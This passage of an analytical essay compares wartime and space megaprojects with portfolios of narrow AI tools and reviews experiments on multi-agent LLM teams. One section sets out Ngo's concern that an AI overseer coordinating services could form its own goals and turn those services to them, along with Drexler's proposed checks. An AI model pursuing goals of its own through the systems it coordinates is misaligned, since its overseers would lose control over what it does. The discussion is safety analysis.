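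| War on Cancer: a cure | Missed its 1976 target | Open-ended | — | National Cancer Institute | No general cure, better treatments |
| Genesis Mission: faster science | Running since 2025 | More than $5 billion in federal commitments | 342 institutions in July 2026 | Gil, with limited powers | Too early to judge |
| Chinese EUV program: chipmaking machine | Running, chips wanted by 2028 | — | Thousands of engineers | Huawei | Prototype produces light |

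The Apollo staffing figure in nexxworks' *As the original moonshot turns 50, we still need public support* (2019) covers companies and universities as well as NASA. Counting years from the political decision makes some programs look faster than they were, because work had already begun. Convair, for example, started work on Atlas in 1946.

### How much the money explains

In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 percent of U.S. gross domestic product (GDP), according to the Congressional Research Service. But the Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal spending, while Apollo took 2.2 percent, because the wartime budget was much larger relative to the economy. These figures imply that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP in the Manhattan Project's peak year and about 18 percent in Apollo's.

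The same comparison includes a well-funded program that achieved much less. After the oil embargo of 1973, the United States spent heavily on new energy technology, averaging about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars from 1975 to 1980, the same as Apollo's annual average. By 2008 the total had reached $118 billion, more than Apollo had cost. The effort never had one goal, because officials wanted secure, cheap and clean energy, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Private companies and households also had to want the results. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the government had created to support large fuel plants, closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

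In 2009 some members of Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" with seven technical targets, from efficient buildings to nuclear fusion. The House rejected it by 256 votes to 172.

Energy research never took more than 0.1 percent of GDP, so it was a smaller effort than Apollo relative to the economy. Still, a shortage of money is unlikely to stop a rich state from building a tool portfolio. Aguirre estimated in March 2025 that the people and money devoted to AI already equaled a dozen Manhattan Projects and several Apollos.

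### Five advantages, checked against the failures

Five advantages come up repeatedly in accounts of the successful programs, though some of the failed programs had them too: a goal with a clear test, a single customer, priority over rivals, money for duplicate efforts, and someone with authority over the whole program.

The N1 had as clear an overall test as Apollo, but the two programs differed more in how well engineers could test the parts. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) argues that Apollo's managers could define success for each component, so engineers could discard bad solutions without a political argument and learn from the results. Korolev's engineers never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground. DARPA's land vehicle likewise had a clear test for the whole but not for its parts.

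Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, place more importance on the customer. The US government developed the bomb and the Moon rocket for its own use, so it didn't have to persuade millions of buyers to give up something cheaper or more familiar. The failed programs fit this explanation well. Japan's logic machines and DARPA's land vehicle had no eager buyer, and the armed forces, which largely controlled the N1's funding, did not want the rocket.

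Priority also separates most of the successes from most of the failures, but it is partly a result of success. Governments lose patience with programs that keep failing, as the Soviet government did with the N1. The Congressional Research Service traces the commitment to the bomb and to Apollo to fear of an enemy. That fear could explain the money and the quick decisions as well as the priority, so some of the effects attributed to priority may come from fear.

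Duplication is the weakest item on the list. Groves and Schriever both funded duplicate efforts, but NASA mostly chose one design and one contractor for each part of Apollo. The Soviet Union funded a great deal of duplication in its Moon program, which suffered because nobody could merge the rival projects or move people between them, as Groves and Oppenheimer did in 1944.

Coordinating a megaproject takes authority over the whole program. According to NASA, Apollo's managers centralized authority over design, purchasing, manufacturing, testing and operations. Korolev had no such authority outside his own bureau, and DARPA's managers kept leaving. Fuchi's institute in Japan had steady leadership, but that was not enough for it to succeed.

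None of the five advantages is enough by itself, and it's hard to say which are necessary. A program can have or lack each one, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, but the table contains only ten programs old enough to judge, and five of those succeeded with much the same combination. A government that copied the whole list would probably copy some advantages that made no difference.

### Successes are easier to remember

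People cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, which introduces selection bias, the error that results when the outcome of a case affects whether anyone looks at it. Suppose governments start 20 crash programs, of which five succeed and 15 fail, and people later remember 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures. They will remember four successes and an average of 1.5 failures, so the success rate will appear to be about 73 percent when it was actually 25 percent.

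Secrecy adds to the bias. The Soviet government hid the N1 for 15 years after suspending it, so anyone who studied Moon programs in 1980 would have found one attempt and one success. The table isn't a fair sample either, because historians write more about big successes and spectacular disappointments than about programs that ended with little notice.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has assembled a much broader sample. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. It ranges from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants. The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023) adds that the projects are both public and private, and that businesses misjudge costs and risks as readily as governments do. Flyvbjerg and his coauthor Dan Gardner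 gave the main results in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club:

- Nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget.
- 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time.
- 0.5 percent finish on budget and on time and also deliver the promised benefits.

Flyvbjerg thinks the way governments choose projects is partly to blame. The proposals that look best on paper, and so get built, tend to be the ones whose promoters have most underestimated the costs and exaggerated the benefits.

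The figures are open to several objections. They count a project that finishes a week late as a failure, just as they do the James Webb Space Telescope, which went 450 percent over budget. They also depend on which estimate counts as the budget. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, have criticized Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport projects partly for this reason, since an early estimate may describe a smaller project than the one eventually built. The full database isn't public, so outsiders can't easily check how projects were chosen for it. And because the percentages describe how projects finish, they are little help with the N1, which was never completed.

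The main difficulty for the argument about AI tools is that Flyvbjerg measures whether projects went as promised, not whether they reached their goals. The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. It cost $2.2 billion by 1946, nearly 15 times as much, so by Flyvbjerg's standard it failed badly. The Webb telescope also went far over budget, yet it works very well. Flyvbjerg's data are strong evidence that a state shouldn't trust its own forecast of a megaproject's cost or completion date, but much weaker evidence about how often an all-out effort eventually reaches its goal.

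### A machine without a customer and a war without a theory

The Super Collider was to be a ring-shaped particle accelerator, 54 miles around, underground south of Dallas. Physicists knew how to build it, and its designers could specify exactly how much energy its beams should have. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion, most of the foreign money officials had hoped for had not arrived, and the Cold War was over. Congress canceled the project that October, after builders had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

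In 2012 physicists at a smaller European accelerator found the Higgs boson, a particle the Super Collider was meant to look for. The plan had been scientifically sound, but the federal government didn't need the machine enough to keep paying for it.

The War on Cancer had political support but lacked the scientific knowledge it needed. It began with the National Cancer Act of 1971, after campaigners had compared curing cancer to landing on the Moon. Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, said that only will, money and planning were missing. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) gives the target as a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity".

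When the War on Cancer began, biologists did not know what made cells cancerous. They disagreed about whether to look for cures or for ways to prevent the disease, and critics say that researchers who suspected viruses caused cancer took much of the budget. Cancer also turned out to be many diseases, so no single result could have met the program's goal.

In 1992 a group of 68 scientists declared that the program had not stopped the growth of cancer cases or cancer deaths. But the US death rate from cancer had just peaked, and it has since fallen by about a third because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Some of that treatment came out of the basic research the program had funded, decades after the promised date. Henrekson and colleagues accept that the program wasn't a failure in every respect. They also chose their cases because the results had disappointed people,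 which is selection bias in the other direction, and they don't claim that three such cases prove a general rule.

### The Moon and the ghetto

Richard Nelson, an economist who had modeled the use of parallel prototypes at RAND, asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schooling in its poor, segregated city neighborhoods. He partly blamed politics, but put more weight on a lack of know-how. Apollo's engineers were extending technologies that already worked, agreed on the aim and could easily see what succeeded. Nobody had comparable knowledge of how to end poverty, and people disagreed about what the problem was.

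Nelson's later paper, *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), argues that know-how grows quickly in some fields and hardly at all in others because progress depends on being able to experiment. People have to be able to take a technique out of its normal surroundings, vary it, get a clear result fairly soon, and repeat the result elsewhere. Lime juice met these conditions. It prevented scurvy on any ship, and sailors could use it long before anyone had heard of vitamins. A teaching method that works in an experimental school often fails in an ordinary one, because so much depends on the teacher, the other children and life at home. Its lasting effects may also take years to appear.

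Apollo was well placed by this standard, because engineers could shake a component in a laboratory and learn a good deal about how it would behave during a launch.

Nelson's distinction also applies among biological problems, so it does not simply separate engineering problems from social ones. He notes that doctors had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer. At least as things stood in 1971, the War on Cancer had more in common with the schools than with the Moon landing.

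Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, say that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the wrong models for problems such as climate change. Those programs could stop once the technology worked, whereas an effort against climate change has to continue for decades and needs private companies to help pay for new technologies and adopt them. They still favor other kinds of state programs. Mowery and colleagues recommend, for example, the model of American agricultural research, in which state and federal governments share the cost and local research stations adapt the work to their own soil and crops. Studies have consistently found high returns on this spending. The Genesis Mission, with its 297 separate projects, looks more like agricultural research than like the Manhattan Project, to which Trump's order compares it.

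The economist Mariana Mazzucato is more hopeful about Apollo as a model. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, sums up her book *Mission Economy* as claiming that governments could solve problems such as poverty and dementia if only they used Apollo's methods. That summary is a little unfair, because Mazzucato (2018), in *Mission Thinking*, concedes that today's problems are more "wicked" than a Moon landing, meaning that people disagree about what they are and how to solve them. She proposes turning each broad challenge into missions with concrete targets and time limits, such as making 100 cities carbon neutral by 2030 or halving dementia, and letting several sectors try competing solutions. Mazzucato (2018), in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, argues that a well-designed mission can bring in the understanding of politics and society that Nelson found missing.

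The weak point is the step from challenge to mission, because a government can meet its target without achieving the purpose behind it. Mazzucato praises Germany's energy transition for tackling carbon emissions with clear targets, one of which was to stop using nuclear power by 2022. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, only a few months late. But reactors emit hardly any carbon dioxide, so closing them did nothing to cut emissions.

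Sweden's program to build a million homes between 1965 and 1974 is a more disputed case. It produced 1,006,000 homes, and a book to which Mazzucato contributed compares it with Apollo. Henrekson and colleagues object that about 20,000 apartments stood empty in the early 1970s, but that is only 2 percent of the total. Their more serious complaint is that many of the new suburbs were unattractive and later suffered from crime and unrest. The number of homes built can't show whether they are right about that.

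Issues in Science and Technology concludes that Mazzucato has not answered Nelson, because she doesn't explain how the method would work when people can't agree on what counts as success. That criticism seems right for poverty, but her distinction between challenges and missions is more useful for aims a state might pursue against a rival.

### Building a weapon and deterring a rival

Mazzucato told Gilman in *The Mission-Oriented Government* that the Cold War was the challenge behind Apollo, and that nothing would have happened if the US government had stopped at naming the challenge. Somebody had to turn it into a mission. The Manhattan Project began with the same step, when fear of a German bomb became a plan to build an American one. Political leaders and their advisers took these steps before there was any work to divide among specialists. Engineers could later test whether they had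 built a bomb, but not whether building one was the right response to the fear of a German bomb, which Germany turned out to be nowhere near having.

Polaris had one aim that was easy to test and another that was much harder to test. Its engineers could fire test missiles repeatedly and measure how far each one missed. But the missile's purpose was to deter the Soviet Union by convincing its leaders that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. No attack came, which is what one would expect whether Polaris deterred them or they had never intended to attack.

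Deterrence meets none of Nelson's conditions. Nobody can test it in a laboratory, its successes look the same as cases where nobody intended to attack, and a threat that restrains one government may provoke another.

Missile defense falls in between. Engineers can test an interceptor against a practice warhead, but a rival can respond to a working defense by adding decoys or building more missiles. Arms Control Wonk (2012) contrasts Reagan's missile defense program with the Moon landings on political grounds, noting that the landings were less divisive and produced visible successes. It was at least as important that a rival could respond to missile defense, whereas Apollo's engineers could plan around the Moon's known orbit.

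A government that followed Mazzucato could divide deterrence into missions that can be tested, such as keeping a submarine hidden during a search or a communications link working through an attack. Apollo's methods would suit these missions, and AI tools might too. Someone would still have to judge how the rival's leaders would interpret the results. A system for finding enemy submarines could pass every test and still make war more likely, because a rival that feared losing its missiles might fire them first.

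## How narrow the human specialists were

For megaprojects to show that narrow AI tools could add up to general capability, the people who worked on them should have been narrow specialists. The Manhattan Project is the best test of this because Leslie Groves deliberately kept most of its workers ignorant of everything outside their own jobs.

### Need to know

Groves relied on compartmentalization, the same need-to-know rule that Huawei reportedly uses in its chipmaking program. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that managers divided employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials split up the plants' blueprints so that no one person could learn much from them, and they made manufacturers produce an item in one place and assemble it in another. Even scientists at laboratories working on the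 same bomb needed a written agreement before they could exchange information. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton listed what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could share and named the people who could share it. They ruled out any exchange about production reactors, weapons or schedules.

Los Alamos was more open internally. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where its senior scientists could discuss their problems freely, although the Nuclear Museum notes that this openness did not extend outside the laboratory. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo from the same June in which Oppenheimer sought a middle ground for the laboratory.

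Groves thought compartmentalization protected the secret and also made people work better, because they would "stick to their knitting". Many scientists thought it hindered their work. The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more use elsewhere, and complained of having "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who worked at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if compartmentalization had not stopped people from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235.

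Szilard's figure is a guess, and it is not evidence against Groves in particular. When Groves took over in September 1942, the project was already choosing among ways to produce uranium-235. The delay Szilard described must have come earlier, when civilian committees ran the work under their own secrecy rules. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, was more balanced in September 1945. He conceded that the Army had needed to be strict, but said that secrecy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

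Nobody measured that harm, and the best-known complaints came from scientists. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves saw their work as only one of many critical components. A rule that slowed physicists might have done little harm to the people running the plants.

### The calutron operators

The best evidence for this comes from Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, whose separation machines were called calutrons. At Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, everyone who ran a calutron had a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering. Y-12 needed far more operators than it could find with those degrees. Labor was scarce, and according to the National Park Service the plant employed 22,000 people at its peak. Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran it, therefore hired young women, many straight out of high school.

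Y-12's history column *Both construction and operations continue to increase* describes the training of Gladys Owens, who worked at the plant. She remembered a man in authority telling her class that he could teach them how to do the job but could not tell them what they would be doing. Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, recalled giving employees cover stories, including one that the plant made a catalyst for gasoline.

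Each operator sat at a control panel and turned knobs to keep the meters at the readings she had learned. Engineers deliberately kept the job this simple. The correct readings would have changed as the uranium going into the machines became more enriched, so the engineers added shunts, which divert part of the current around a meter, to let operators keep aiming for the same number. Eventually, one operator could look after two to four panels.

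The operators are famous for beating the scientists in a contest. In ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025), Nichols recalls telling Lawrence that the young women were producing more than his PhDs. When Lawrence replied that the PhDs weren't trying, Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still won. Y-12's *Bob Ellingson remembers*, based on an interview with a man who trained the operators, says instead that Tennessee Eastman set up the contest, with an equal number of machines on each side. Both versions give much the same explanation. The scientists kept adjusting the controls or investigating small fluctuations, while the operators left the controls alone until a meter reached its upper or lower limit.

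A short calculation shows why leaving the controls alone could work. Suppose that a machine on a fixed setting gives readings that vary randomly around the right value, with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread). A conscientious operator answers every deviation with an equal and opposite adjustment. But the deviation was random and would have gone away by itself, so the adjustment adds a new error to the next reading's own random error. The variance becomes

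σ² + σ² = 2σ².

The operator's corrections have doubled it. A wide limit avoids most of this and still catches a real fault if the reading drifts far enough.

The contest is poorly documented. These accounts omit how much uranium each side produced and how long the contest lasted, and Nichols and Ellingson both had reason to welcome the result. But the wider claim doesn't depend on the contest, since Y-12 produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with operators who mostly didn't know what they were making.

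The operators could do this because other people had already done the less predictable work. Nichols recalled that Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they had learned how to operate it, then handed it over. When something went wrong, the operators called their supervisors, according to the Department of Energy. A narrow AI tool or a fairly simple automatic controller could do the operators' part.

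### Green water at Oak Ridge

Another story from Oak Ridge shows compartmentalization working much less well. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman, who was a young physicist during the war, recalls that staff at Oak Ridge kept making mistakes when they measured how much uranium-235 their samples contained, although Los Alamos had sent them instructions. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on visiting the plant, against the Army's wishes. There he saw workers wheeling along a container of green liquid, which was uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. When they said they would, he asked if it wouldn't explode.

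The Army had considered and dismissed this danger, because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman says a dangerous reaction could start in water with perhaps a hundredth as much material.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to sort it out. He found that Segrè had noticed one large stack of boxes but not another on the far side of the same wall. An officer then told him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman refused because he thought people could not obey such rules unless they understood them. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain. The plant's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning.

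Feynman told this story long after the war, and he enjoyed telling stories, so he may have embellished the dialogue. But the physics is sound, and it explains why the calutron method would not have worked here. An operator can keep a meter within limits without knowing what it measures, but a rule for storing uranium is much harder to follow without understanding it, because the person who writes it can't foresee every container, doorway and adjoining room.

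### The computing group at Los Alamos

Feynman's other well-known story is about how much faster people worked once they knew what they were working on. From April 1944, Los Alamos simulated implosion on IBM punched-card machines designed for business accounting. A deck of cards described the bomb at one instant, and running the deck through about a dozen operations advanced the simulation by one short time step. Most of the operators were soldiers with technical training. According to Feynman, nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

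After taking over the work in early 1945, Feynman got permission to give the operators a lecture on it. He remembered a "complete transformation", after which they worked through the night without supervision and invented several of the programs the group used.

Two researchers at Los Alamos have since gone back to the records and recollections. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, and Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, give figures that differ from Feynman's:

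| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months |
| Archer | Less than 1 a month | 12 in 4 months (April to July 1945) |
| Lewis | 8 by the end of 1944 | 17 in 1945 |

Feynman and Archer agree that the group eventually solved three problems a month, but Feynman seems to have remembered the earlier period as worse than it was. The machines had been running for almost nine months by the end of 1944, so Lewis's figure of eight problems comes to about 0.9 a month. Output therefore rose to about 3.4 times its earlier rate, not nine times.

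Other changes may explain part of even this smaller increase. Faster multiplying machines came into use in November 1944. Stanley Frankel, who had become so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, left the group in January 1945. Neither change fits the timing very well, because Archer finds that the group completed nothing in March and thinks Feynman probably gave his lecture in April.

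A stronger rival explanation is that the group began running up to three problems at once, on cards of different colors, so fewer machines stood idle. Archer considers this a major part of the speedup. It isn't clear whose idea it was. Lewis credits the operators, while OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, credits Feynman. If the operators thought of it because they now understood the work, it counts as a result of the lecture, but if Feynman thought of it, the group might have gained much of the extra speed without learning anything about the bomb.

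Lewis also describes a group of about 25 people, most of them women, who worked well on desk calculators without any such lecture. Their first supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into simple steps on a form. When Feynman set the group against the IBM machines, it kept up for two days, until the people got tired. One woman who did calculations at Los Alamos told the Nuclear Museum that she knew her work had to do with the war and asked no questions.

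People could evidently do good work without understanding it when somebody else had planned every step. The IBM operators' understanding mattered most when the planned steps were too slow. Shortly before the bomb test of July 1945, the physicist Robert Christy asked for results on the final design within about a month. Feynman thought this was impossible, but the operators agreed to set aside all other problems and try. Then Feynman's wife died, and he was away for three days.

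When he came back, he saw cards of several colors going around and thought the operators had broken the rule about running only one problem. In fact they had invented a way to correct mistakes without stopping. Normally, an error meant repeating the calculation from that point. But the operators had noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, and then the neighbors of those. So they could leave the full deck of 50 cards running and recalculate a small deck of about ten from around the error. The small deck went around faster, caught up with the large one, and replaced the spoiled cards, and the operators finished in time.

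### A narrow job is not a narrow mind

The operators invented a method of error correction without being asked, and Segrè noticed a danger of explosion at Oak Ridge, though he had not been sent there to look for one. Their assignments were narrow, but they brought general intelligence to them. The argument from megaprojects to AI tools tends to treat people who were assigned one task as if they could do only that task.

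The wartime recollections contain many smaller examples. At Los Alamos, sending broken calculators away for repair held up the work, so Feynman and a colleague took off the covers, against the rules, and learned to fix the machines themselves. Naomi Livesay arrived to find that her job no longer existed, because the group that had hired her was working on the plutonium gun. She was soon programming the IBM machines for implosion instead. Many others changed subjects in the 1944 reorganization.

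Even a confused question could be useful. On a later visit to Oak Ridge, two engineers showed Feynman the blueprints of a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. Feynman couldn't read the symbols. He pointed to one that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers understood at once what his question implied, traced the pipes up and down the drawings, and told him he had found a fault.

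A narrow AI tool may do none of these things. A program that only predicts protein shapes won't ask why they are needed, learn to repair its computer, or object that its instructions no longer make sense.

This breadth might matter even if people seldom use it. If each of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 people had to do something important outside the assigned task once in 1,000 working days, that would happen 130 times a day on average across the project. The true rate is unknown, and many of these moments would have been trivial, but a study of what people did on an ordinary day could easily miss them.

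A government could try to avoid the problem by giving routine work to narrow tools and keeping some people to handle exceptions, the role supervisors had at Y-12. This would work well for exceptions that a tool can recognize, such as a meter reading outside its limits. It wouldn't have helped with the green water, because the workers handling it saw nothing unusual to report. The danger was noticed only because someone who understood neutrons happened to walk past.

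The calutron operators and the people at the desk calculators show that people can do much of a megaproject's work while understanding very little of it, but not that workers incapable of understanding more could fill every post.

### Ngo's dilemma and Drexler's answer

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the corresponding problem for AI in *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler's 2019 report on his model, "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). Ngo argues that it gets harder to make sure each AI service is safe as the services become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single, unified agent.

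He accepts that separate services will be useful. He thinks it quite likely that they will be able to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds one system that is superhuman at nearly everything. But he has doubts about combining them, and he gives several reasons.

Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. He couldn't see how to split this between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He accepts that a general AI might consist of modules, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, each module's role. AI systems that learned their own internal divisions were already outperforming those with divisions designed by people. DARPA's contractors had the same difficulty in the 1980s,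 when they couldn't agree where a robot vehicle's vision ended and its reasoning began.

Ngo also points out that different tasks often need the same mental abilities. If many services need to understand both language and cause and effect, it may be cheaper to build one system that has those abilities and can pick up new tasks quickly.

Ngo's most serious worry is about the "overseer" that combines the services. To combine them for a new task, it would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out and monitor plans over long periods, which makes it hard to keep its own task narrow. If it developed goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their real disagreement is about how well an overseer built that way would perform.

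The Manhattan Project faced this dilemma with its human workers. The calutron operators knew very few secrets they could give away, but they relied on other people whenever something unexpected happened. The scientists at Los Alamos understood so much of the weapon that they could move from one problem to another, but that knowledge also let one of them, Klaus Fuchs, give the design to the Soviet Union.

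Drexler points out that dividing labor doesn't mean dividing competence. An organization that found weak services hard to combine could therefore put strong ones in the same roles, which could resolve half the dilemma.

The strong systems would then have to be made safe, and for this Drexler relies mainly on how the roles fit together. A planning system has to describe its plan in a form that other systems can carry out, so people and critics can also inspect the plan and reject it if it is badly explained. He expects this openness, together with fixed budgets and independent monitors, to make failures less catastrophic even if each system does only roughly what people intend, and only most of the time.

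The history of megaprojects supports this proposal better than it supports a portfolio of narrow tools. Megaprojects put generally capable people into limited roles and had other people check their work, which is close to what Drexler recommends for AI. A state that copied them could still use narrow tools for the many jobs that resemble running a calutron, but it would need general models or people in many other posts. Some of those posts would look routine, because nobody can know beforehand which ones will need someone like Segrè.

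That state's safety would then depend on whether its AI systems stay within their roles and check one another honestly. Researchers have begun to test this on groups of AI agents.

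## Whether the same methods hold teams of AI systems together

An AI agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. Researchers build teams of agents by giving each one a role, such as planner, programmer or reviewer, but the agents are usually copies of one general model with different instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of Claude 4.

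Most experiments on AI teams test something close to Drexler's agency architecture, where general models can fill limited roles, so they are weaker evidence about a portfolio of narrow tools. But the researchers use methods familiar from megaprojects, such as dividing the work, specifying what agents pass to each other, putting one agent in charge, or having some agents check others.

### A million steps without an error

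Small errors ruin long chains of work. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and any error spoils the result, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each step in a task has a 99.9% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a failure is about one in 22,000. The designers of the Atlas and N1 rockets faced the same problem with parts instead of steps.

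Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got past this problem by dividing a task as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

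They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap general model from OpenAI, and handled each move like this:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Its whole job is to give the next move and the position that results.
2. Software discards the answer if it is very long or in the wrong format, because both are signs of confusion.
3. More copies answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
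4. The winning position goes to the copies that handle the next move.

If each copy is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to choose, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 0.999 chance of being correct, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35 percent chance of completing all the moves without an error. Requiring a lead of three would raise that chance to 99.9 percent. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

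Voting was practical because each job was tiny. If each copy planned 100 moves, two copies would rarely produce identical plans, so the system would have to discard far more work before enough plans matched.

This experiment comes closest, of all those on AI teams, to the work of the calutron operators at Oak Ridge. Each copy did one simple thing without needing to know how the whole task was going, and the position of the disks was all the information one copy had to pass to the next. A narrow tool could have done the job just as well. People had already divided the task and put the strategy in every copy's instructions, so the experiment tested whether a team could carry out a plan, not whether it could make one. Meyerson and colleagues have begun testing a version that also uses agents to propose and vote on ways of splitting a task. It gave promising results on multiplying large numbers,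 another task with a well-known method.

The formula also assumes the copies make mistakes independently. In a trial with 10,000 of the moves, two runs never made a mistake on the same move. But in the full run, some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If Meyerson and colleagues had kept the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes would both have been wrong on many more moves than expected by chance.

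Voting among copies of an AI system makes a wrong result more likely if the wrong answer is more common. If each copy is right only 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a correct result from 40 percent to 23 percent.

### Which work gains from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave single agents and teams comparable computing budgets. They organized the teams in four ways:

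- In an independent team, agents work separately, and software joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also talk directly.

The table shows how much higher or lower the average success rate was for the best and worst kinds of team than for a single agent. The differences are relative, so the 81 percent gain in finance means a rise from 35 percent to 63 percent.

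| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, working in a team made almost no difference. The gains in finance came from tasks that were easy to divide. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings.

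The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up computing the team needed for the task.

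The results partly support having an integrator. Independent teams, which had none, did worst of the four kinds on every set of tasks except typed commands. But coordination took many extra tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that a centralized team needs nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well, and a hybrid team more than six times as many.

They also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralized teams by only 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

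Teams seldom helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, because the study used models from the GPT-5 generation or earlier and its statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results on new data. Every task in the study was also small enough for one agent to attempt. A megaproject is far too large for one participant, so it may still need a team even as models improve.

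Later experiments also found that coordination hurt performance. *CooperBench* (2026) tested whether coding agents could work as teammates and found that cooperating agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload, an effect it calls the "curse of coordination".

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. On application-development tasks, teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more. This measures efficiency rather than the best result a team can reach, and a government in a hurry might accept a lot of waste, as Groves did. Still, eight agents is far fewer than the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project.

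### Failures at the boundaries

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of such disappointing results. They assembled more than 1,600 records of work by agent teams from seven popular systems, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

- Some failures came from the design of the system. For example, agents ignored the task's specifications, repeated steps or lost track of earlier conversation.
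- Others arose between agents, such as when one failed to ask for clarification or ignored what another had told it.
- The rest were failures of checking, where nobody properly tested the result.

An Apollo manager would recognize most of this list. Cemri and colleagues found that clearer roles and better checks improved results, as one would expect from the megaprojects.

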